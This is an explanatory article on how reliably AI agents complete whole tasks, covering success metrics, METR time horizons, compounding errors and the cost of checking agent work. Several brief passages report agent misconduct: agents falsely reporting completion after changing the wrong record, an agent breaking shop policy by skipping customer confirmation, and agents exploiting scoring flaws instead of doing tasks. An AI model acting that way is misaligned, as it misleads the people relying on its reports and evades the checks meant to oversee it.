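# How reliably AI agents complete whole tasks: success thresholds, correlated failures, rare severe errors, silent errors and the cost of checking

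## What it means for an AI agent to be reliable

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent may be able to do such a job but still fail at it on some attempts, so its reliability is how consistently it finishes the job to the required standard.

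An agent's success rate depends on both the model and the software around it, so the same model may do better or worse in another product. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this software the harness or scaffold and points out that any test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together.

### What counts as finishing

End-to-end success means that the agent finishes the whole task to the required standard without human help. Partial progress counts as failure, which is usually how the person who handed over the job sees it. For example, an agent that finds an order and confirms that the customer qualifies for a refund has still failed if it never issues the money.

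An agent's final report doesn't establish that it completed the task either. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In many tests, a program rather than a person judges the result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and four universities, uses a strict version of this. After each attempt at an office task, a set of checks inspects the company's records. Each check returns 1 or 0 and the score is their product, so the attempt fails if any check fails. An agent that issues the right refund but also alters another customer's order fails.

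Automatic scoring is sometimes wrong too. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the scoring program marked the attempt as a failure.

### Capability and reliability

Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 invoices to enter each week, and the agent enters 90% of them correctly. The firm can expect about 100 failures a week, but it can't tell from the success rate whether the agent always fails on the same kinds of invoice or has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each one. If the failures are always on invoices from three particular suppliers, the firm can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent with some confidence. It can't do this if every invoice is equally likely to fail.

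To separate the two cases, researchers run the same task several times and use three measures:

- pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and makes three independent attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so pass@3 is about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, so pass^3 is about 42%. With ten attempts, the same agent has a pass@10 of nearly 100% and a pass^10 of under 6%.

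A high pass@k is evidence of capability: can the agent ever do this? A high pass^k is evidence of reliability: will it do this every time? Which one a user should care about depends mostly on whether there is a cheap way to pick out the good attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of software tests can let an agent try five times and keep whichever version passes. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt, and so does an invoice, unless somebody is prepared to undo the first payment. (Usage varies a little. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, count success on a single attempt as capability and keep "reliability" for success on every repeat.)

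The multiplication above works for a single task with a fixed chance of success. Across several tasks, very different patterns of success can produce the same average. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. In both rows below, 24 of the 40 attempts succeed.

| Pattern of success | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
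|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks solved on every attempt, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nine tasks solved on some attempts, none on all four | 60% | 90% | 0% |

The agent in the second row is more capable than the other but much less reliable. The two look equal if you see only the 60%.

### The τ-bench result

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test that the customer-service AI company Sierra released in June 2024, made this distinction familiar. It simulated an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and included a similar simulation of an airline. The agent received a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the records. A second language model played the customer, following instructions that the agent could not see. At the end, a program compared the database with the only correct final state and checked the agent's replies for the required facts.

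The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues found that its chance of solving the same retail task eight times out of eight was just under 25%. The customer's request was identical on every run. The researchers had set the agent's randomness to zero but left the simulated customer's on, so the runs differed mainly in the customer's wording.

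In one of the failures, the agent came close to succeeding. A customer wanted to exchange a couple of items from an order, but the shop allowed only one exchange per order, so all the items had to be exchanged together. The agent exchanged the first item straight away, which made it impossible to exchange the second.

The fall from 61% to 25% is steep, but it would have been much steeper if every retail task had carried the same 61% chance of success. The agent would then have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The tasks must therefore have differed a great deal, with the agent handling some almost every time and failing more often on others. A firm in the position described above would want to know which tasks the agent handles reliably.

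Yao and colleagues also gave the formula that later tests use. Run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so that task contributes 54% to pass^2.

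The paper acknowledges that its scoring had limits. An agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm, which broke the shop's policy, and still pass because the final records matched. In one run through the retail tasks, the agent failed 40 times, and four of those failures came from typos or ambiguities in the tasks, which the researchers then corrected. Khanal and colleagues mislabel the 25% as "pass@8", which would mean that GPT-4o failed all eight attempts on three quarters of the tasks, a far worse result than the real one.

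GPT-4o is long out of date, but newer models still show the gap. Li and colleagues gave 2026 models 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), succeeded on 57.4% of single attempts, about nine points behind Opus, but solved only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times, about thirty points behind. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest case of capability without reliability, as it solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% every time.

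### Time horizon: the length of a task in human hours

An agent that is reliable on small tasks may fail at most large ones, so a success rate means little without a measure of task size. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success as a function of task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

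A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human, not by how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in half an hour, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Similarly, an agent that runs unattended all night does not necessarily have an eight-hour horizon. This confusion is common. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that people have often misinterpreted METR's best-known graph. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks, which will make the numbers easier to misread.

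METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average but know nothing about the project's code or its history, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the system might need much less time for the same job.

METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could work on them at the same time. The firm's 1,000 invoices are likewise a task of a few minutes, repeated. An agent with a 50% horizon of many hours can certainly enter an invoice, but the horizon doesn't directly measure how many invoices it will get wrong in a thousand.

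An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR looked at how an agent running on GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

### A thousand jobs a week

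If the firm gives the agent a thousand jobs a week, about 100 fail at a 90% success rate, ten at 99%, and one at 99.9%. The success rate the firm requires before it hands over the work is its reliability threshold, and the right threshold depends on the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* that high-stakes, unattended work needs a threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 99.999%, the firm would see about one failure every two years.

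Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each job failed independently. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 jobs a week for a firm and completes 90% of them on average. If the failures are independent, there will be between roughly 80 and 120 of them in 19 weeks out of 20, and the firm can employ somebody to deal with them. But if a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, or the developer replaces the model behind the agent, hundreds of jobs may go wrong in the same way on the same day. The average would still be 90% if nine perfect weeks were followed by one in which all 1,000 jobs failed. Having a second agent check the first may not catch correlated failures, if both agents make the same mistake.

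A silent error is a failure that the agent reports as a success, or that nothing in the output reveals. Li and colleagues found many failed attempts that ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, and some agents updated the wrong record while reporting that the job was complete. If half of the firm's 100 failures are obvious, staff see 50 failed jobs and 950 that look finished, about one in nineteen of which is wrong.

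A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. If ninety-nine misfiled invoices cost $20 each to correct, the firm loses about $2,000. If the hundredth failure sends $400,000 to the wrong account, it outweighs all the others combined, and possibly several years of savings. This is tail risk, the risk from rare failures that do far more harm than average. A trial run of a few hundred jobs may easily include no such failure.

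The last question is how long it takes to check the agent's work. Of the 950 invoices that look right, 50 are wrong, and the firm doesn't know which, so somebody has to check them all. At three minutes each, that takes about 47 hours a week, more than one full-time job, and checking can use up most of the time the agent saves. If a clerk needs four minutes to enter an invoice by hand, the week's work takes 67 hours without the agent. With it, checking the 950 and redoing the 100 failures takes about 54 hours, a saving of about a fifth. If each job took half an hour by hand and still three minutes to check, the same agent with the same 90% success rate would save about four fifths of the labour.

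## How failures accumulate over a long task

An agent can save the most labour on long tasks, but these also give it more chances to make a mistake. If one mistake is enough to spoil the result, the risk of failure rises quickly as the task gets longer, even when the error rate is low.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability s, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is s multiplied by itself n times:

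success rate = s^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish 90% of 10-step tasks, about half of 70-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, it would have to cut its mistakes from one in 100 steps to about one in 10,000.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements per step valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for the number of steps:

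n = ln(required success rate) / ln(s)

If the user requires a 50% success rate, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right can take on a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% it can take on 138 steps, and at 99.9% it can take on 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task the agent can take on. On a test of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.5% would look like slow progress, which is one way METR's time horizons could keep doubling while scores on short tests barely move.

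The formula assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a mistake.

Mistakes that cluster in the same attempts cause fewer failed tasks than independent ones, as long as the error rate per step stays the same. In the extreme case, one attempt in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 have no errors. Each step still has a 99% success rate, but the agent finishes 99% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. In an appendix to *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues wrongly derive the opposite, that correlated errors make long tasks fail faster. For that to happen, errors would also have to become more frequent as the task goes on.

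Repairing mistakes also helps. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs half of those mistakes in time finishes 61% of 100-step tasks, the same as an agent with an error rate of 0.5%. If it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 90%.

### A constant hazard rate

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by counting minutes of human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that the agent has not failed so far. If it stays constant, success declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the agent's 50% horizon (T50) is its half-life:

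success rate at length t = 0.5^(t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work as reliably.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would reach 80% on tasks of 77 minutes, 90% on tasks of 36 minutes and 99% on tasks of three and a half minutes.

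Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It was less accurate in places. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, whereas the formula predicts a third. The formula fitted METR's human testers much less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human figures mixed people of different ability.

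### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

success rate at length t = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k describes how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where Ord put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had improved through λ, while k had hardly changed.

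The table applies these values to three workers who all have a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human testers (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Beyond the 50% horizon, the agent does better than the constant-hazard model predicts. Below it, the agent does worse, and that is where anybody who needs reliable work has to operate. With a k of 0.6, the four-hour agent reaches 90% only on tasks of about 10 minutes, instead of 36. (How far the horizon shrinks at 99% depends heavily on which curve one chooses, as the next section explains.)

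METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't follow the risk of failure through a single task, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail from then on. The risk may fall during a task, perhaps because agents mostly fail early, when they misread the request or choose a bad approach, or because they get better at repairing their mistakes as they become familiar with a project. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve of the same shape.

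Suppose half of all tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, that rate would imply success on less than 1% of 16-hour tasks. The agent instead succeeds on 25% of them, because it still completes half of the easy ones. The average hazard appears to fall with task length only because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

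Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises throughout. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, a little below the figure for real agents.

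Running each task several times can help to distinguish between the explanations. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard really fell within each task, with a k of 0.6, that length should be about a tenth of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which it was a little under half. On Zhao's model, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises as the task goes on.

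This calculation has its own weak points, since it assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task made up of the same steps. Zhao tested the second assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check each step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

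So the falling hazard is a good description of how success varies across METR's tasks, but it is weak evidence about what happens during any one task. It gives users little reason to assume that an agent becomes safer to leave alone the longer it runs.

### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a controlled experiment to follow the error rate step by step. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge and the researchers supplied the whole plan, so a failure could only come from carrying it out.

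Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% by the 15th turn. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen that low until the 69th. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly when they did only one of these tasks, so the difficulty lay mostly in keeping track of the total while doing both.

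The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation grew. The longer text could have caused this, as could the models' own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues gave models a record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the record had no errors, so length alone did some harm. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue whatever text they receive, and another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors.

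Larger models did better on long tasks. The largest, with hundreds of billions of parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh and did not refer back to their previous answers.

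Asking models to verify the previous total before each new step worked less well. Sinha and colleagues found that the Gemma models improved at first, but the checking filled up their context (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen thinking models gained little and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check. Deleting old turns worked better, but it suits this task unusually well because a model needs only the latest total.

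These experiments count a task as failed if any total is wrong. Self-conditioning, where errors lead to more errors, begins only after the first error, so it does not explain why the error-free runs are short. It matters more in jobs where the first mistake could have been repaired. The researchers roughly estimate that between 20% and 48% of the failures in three more realistic agent tests similarly involved the agent repeating or building on an earlier mistake.

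Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, the leader in 2025, managed 2,176, against 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. On the same assumption, its chance of having made no errors would fall to 99% after only about 98 steps.

### Does success fall faster than length predicts?

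Khanal and colleagues ran a broader test of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave them to ten open-weight models, for 23,392 attempts in total. With a standard agent loop, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones.

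The paper concludes that reliability falls "super-linearly", meaning faster than a fixed error rate per step would predict. Its main examples are two of the weaker models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22% of long ones, where the s^n formula predicts 33% if long tasks have four times as many steps. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks and 12% of medium ones, where the formula predicts 29% if medium tasks have twice as many steps.

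The multiples of two and four are assumptions, and the pattern is much less clear across all ten models. On the medium tasks, four models did clearly worse than the formula predicts, two roughly matched it and four did better. On the long tasks, eight did better than predicted, though some only narrowly. If length is measured by how long a task takes people, as in Ord's model, success fell far more slowly than predicted. The very long tasks took people at least 24 times as long as the short ones. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the short tasks, so a constant hazard would give it at most a 17% chance on the very long ones, but it succeeded on 79.8% of them.

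How much performance fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the type of work. On a score that gives credit for partial progress, the models' average on software tasks dropped from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while their average on document processing dropped only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some of the document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, because reading a long file is a single action. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25 actions. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong, at least when comparing different kinds of work.

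GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the task in 1% of its attempts at short tasks and 25% of its attempts at very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figure rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors persist from one step to the next. It seems at least as likely that long tasks are harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments, or that the first part of a long task is bigger.

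The paper recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But the whole task succeeds only if every piece does, and four pieces at 92.9% each give only about 74%, which is worse than attempting the whole task at once. Splitting helps if someone checks each piece and reruns the ones that failed, but the checking is extra work. Giving the agents a notepad to record what they had learned made six of the ten models worse on the longer tasks and none better.

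### Repairing mistakes

The s^n formula's most pessimistic assumption is that agents never recover from errors, because they often do. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 without help. They repaired 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. Successful repairs were usually quick, taking a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78.

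Newer models seem to repair a larger share of their errors. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. In the simple model, if both made errors equally often and every unrepaired error made the task fail, repairs would make the longest feasible task 1.8 times as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.9 times as long for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

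Repairing only some of the errors helped little, however. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks themselves, since hard tasks produce more errors and an agent must make at least two errors to repair only some of them. Still, these results are what we would expect if one unrepaired error is usually enough to make an attempt fail.

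An agent also has to notice that something is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke the tools that six models were using. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem 91% of the time, but a wrong value that looked plausible only 59% of the time. Even the 59% figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 27% of the runs with working tools. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference, and the reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts.

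Agents' own mistakes tend not to produce an error message. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message saying that the change succeeded. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 such errors from real attempts at simulated tasks, restored the situation just after each one, and asked 12 models to carry on. A full recovery required the model to undo the damage, finish the task and, if there was a customer, tell them about the error.

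The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, managed this 16% of the time. Telling it that an earlier action had been wrong, or which one, made practically no difference. Giving it a specific repair plan raised the rate to 27%. Across all 12 models, the rate was 2% without help and 5% with a plan.

These rates are far below those of Duan and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Duan and colleagues counted any slip, such as typing into the wrong box, and these are often visible on the next screen. Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had left a lasting change in the records, including some that may have been impossible to fix, and the model was usually taking over from a different one. Even with a repair plan to follow, the best model completed only 54% of the recoveries from errors with a known fix in the two sets of tasks where it ran. Agents seem fairly good at getting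 unstuck but much worse at discovering that they have already done something wrong.

Software around the model can help catch errors and recover from them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. It finds that success on long tasks depends increasingly on how the surrounding software catches failures. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier state after an error, which raised success rates on long tasks.

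Rewinding requires restoring an earlier state, which may not be possible after an email is sent or a payment completed. In 15 of the 129 cases that Dokme and colleagues collected, no available action could undo the error. They also examined 30 attempts state by state to find when repair became impossible. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible.

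## Success at 50%, 80% and 99%

An agent that seldom repairs its mistakes can still have a long time horizon, because METR's best-known figure is set at a 50% success rate. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Nobody has measured it at 99%, and the estimates below range from 14 seconds to two minutes, depending on the curve used.

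### How METR turns attempts into a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes 228 tasks, which take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours.

People usually make about four attempts at each task. METR combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

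ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that also counting people's failed attempts would raise the agents' horizons by 28–47%. A person who gives up after three hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, so counting these attempts would raise the estimates of how long the tasks take.

When too few people succeed at a task, METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. The share is much higher among long tasks, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

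The agent then attempts each task about six times, with limits on its time and the amount of text it can process. A program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR's staff look for attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those marks.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

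The odds of success on a task of length t are (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With a β of 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the fit.

The last step is to find where the curve crosses the required success rate, p. Solving the equation for t gives the formula in METR's technical note of March 2026:

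p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The term in the first brackets is 1 at a 50% success rate, 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a hundredth of it. A lower β makes the curve flatter and widens these gaps.

Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon comes from the same fit as the 50% horizon and is not measured separately. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a later note for METR that the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". If a new model does better than an older one on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, its curve is flatter, and its 80% horizon can be lower.

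### GPT-5 as a worked example

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and newer models have long since overtaken it, but its figures are convenient for showing the arithmetic. METR measured a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported at the time. (On the larger set of tasks from January 2026, METR raised the 50% figure to 214 minutes.)

Putting 137 and 25 into the formula gives a β of about 0.81, so halving the length of a task raises GPT-5's odds of success by about three quarters. The table compares this logistic curve with a Weibull curve through the same two points and a constant-hazard curve that uses only the 50% point.

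| Required success rate | Logistic curve | Weibull curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 8 min | 21 min |
| 95% | 3 min 42 s | 2 min 45 s | 10 min |
| 99% | 29 s | 14 s | 2 min |

The 99% figures all come from fitted curves rather than direct measurement. The constant-hazard curve gives the most optimistic estimate, two minutes, but it misses the 80% figure by a wide margin, which is a reason to distrust it at 99%. The other two curves nearly agree at 90% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. METR's results give little help in choosing between them, because the Weibull and the ordinary logistic did about equally well when METR tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting.

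Both curves approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. Real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, so METR also tried a logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%. Drawn through GPT-5's two points, that curve would put the 99% horizon at about 14 seconds. An agent that failed 2% of even the easiest tasks would have no 99% horizon.

Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar extrapolation in 2025 for the best model in METR's original paper, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour. It estimated a 99% horizon of less than a minute, and noted METR's warning that the data are too limited for estimates at such high success rates.

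METR's researcher estimates in the note that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than METR's whole collection in January 2026. A 99% success rate on 300 tasks means three failures, so a handful of faulty tasks would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says these are harder to design and to time people on.

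### Newer models and the gap between thresholds

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take human experts about 12 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them a little over one hour. The margin of error on the 12-hour estimate is very wide, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

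Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours with a success curve as steep as GPT-5's and about four hours with one as flat as Opus 4.6's.

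Has the gap between the thresholds changed as models improved? The ratios below look as if they rose during 2025 and then jumped. (The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 come from the larger set of tasks.)

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | about 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 min | 20 min | about 5 |
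| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 min | 25 min | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | roughly 10 |

However, GPT-4 had a higher ratio than the 2025 models, so this is not a steady trend. The figure for Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to a few failures on very easy tasks, which can flatten the whole curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one.

METR's curves predicted agents' results most accurately when all the models shared a single slope, which makes the ratio between any two thresholds the same for every model. This is the best evidence that the ratio has stayed about the same. METR tested the predictions by fitting the curves with one family of tasks left out, predicting the results on that family, and repeating this for every family. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the finding on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. The true ratio may still have changed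 a little, but estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. METR's curve assumes a straight-line relationship between length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's predictions improved when they allowed for the flat stretch.

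On a flat stretch, shortening tasks barely improves an agent's reliability, which matters to anyone who needs a high success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is near the long end of the stretch, so a user who wanted slightly more than 80% might have had to cut tasks to a few minutes. Even if models share a slope, the ratio between horizons at different thresholds could vary between models, depending on whether the 80% horizon falls inside the stretch or beyond it.

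METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. If so, they will stay a fixed number of doublings behind the 50% horizon. With GPT-5's slope, the 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind, and the 99% horizon about eight. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. At that pace, agents would reach 80% success on tasks they now complete half the time in about nine months, and 99% in about two and a half years, though the 99% estimate relies on an extrapolated curve.

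### Delegating tasks shorter than the horizon

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can still fail often on shorter tasks. Suppose a programmer had given GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 137 minutes, four unrelated tasks of 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The logistic curve predicts success rates of 86%, 78%, 66% and 53%, so on average about one of the four would fail, and the chance that all four succeeded would be only 23%.

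Even these rates are averages over a particular set of tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian make explicit in their formal definition, so the same agent can have very different horizons on different kinds of work.

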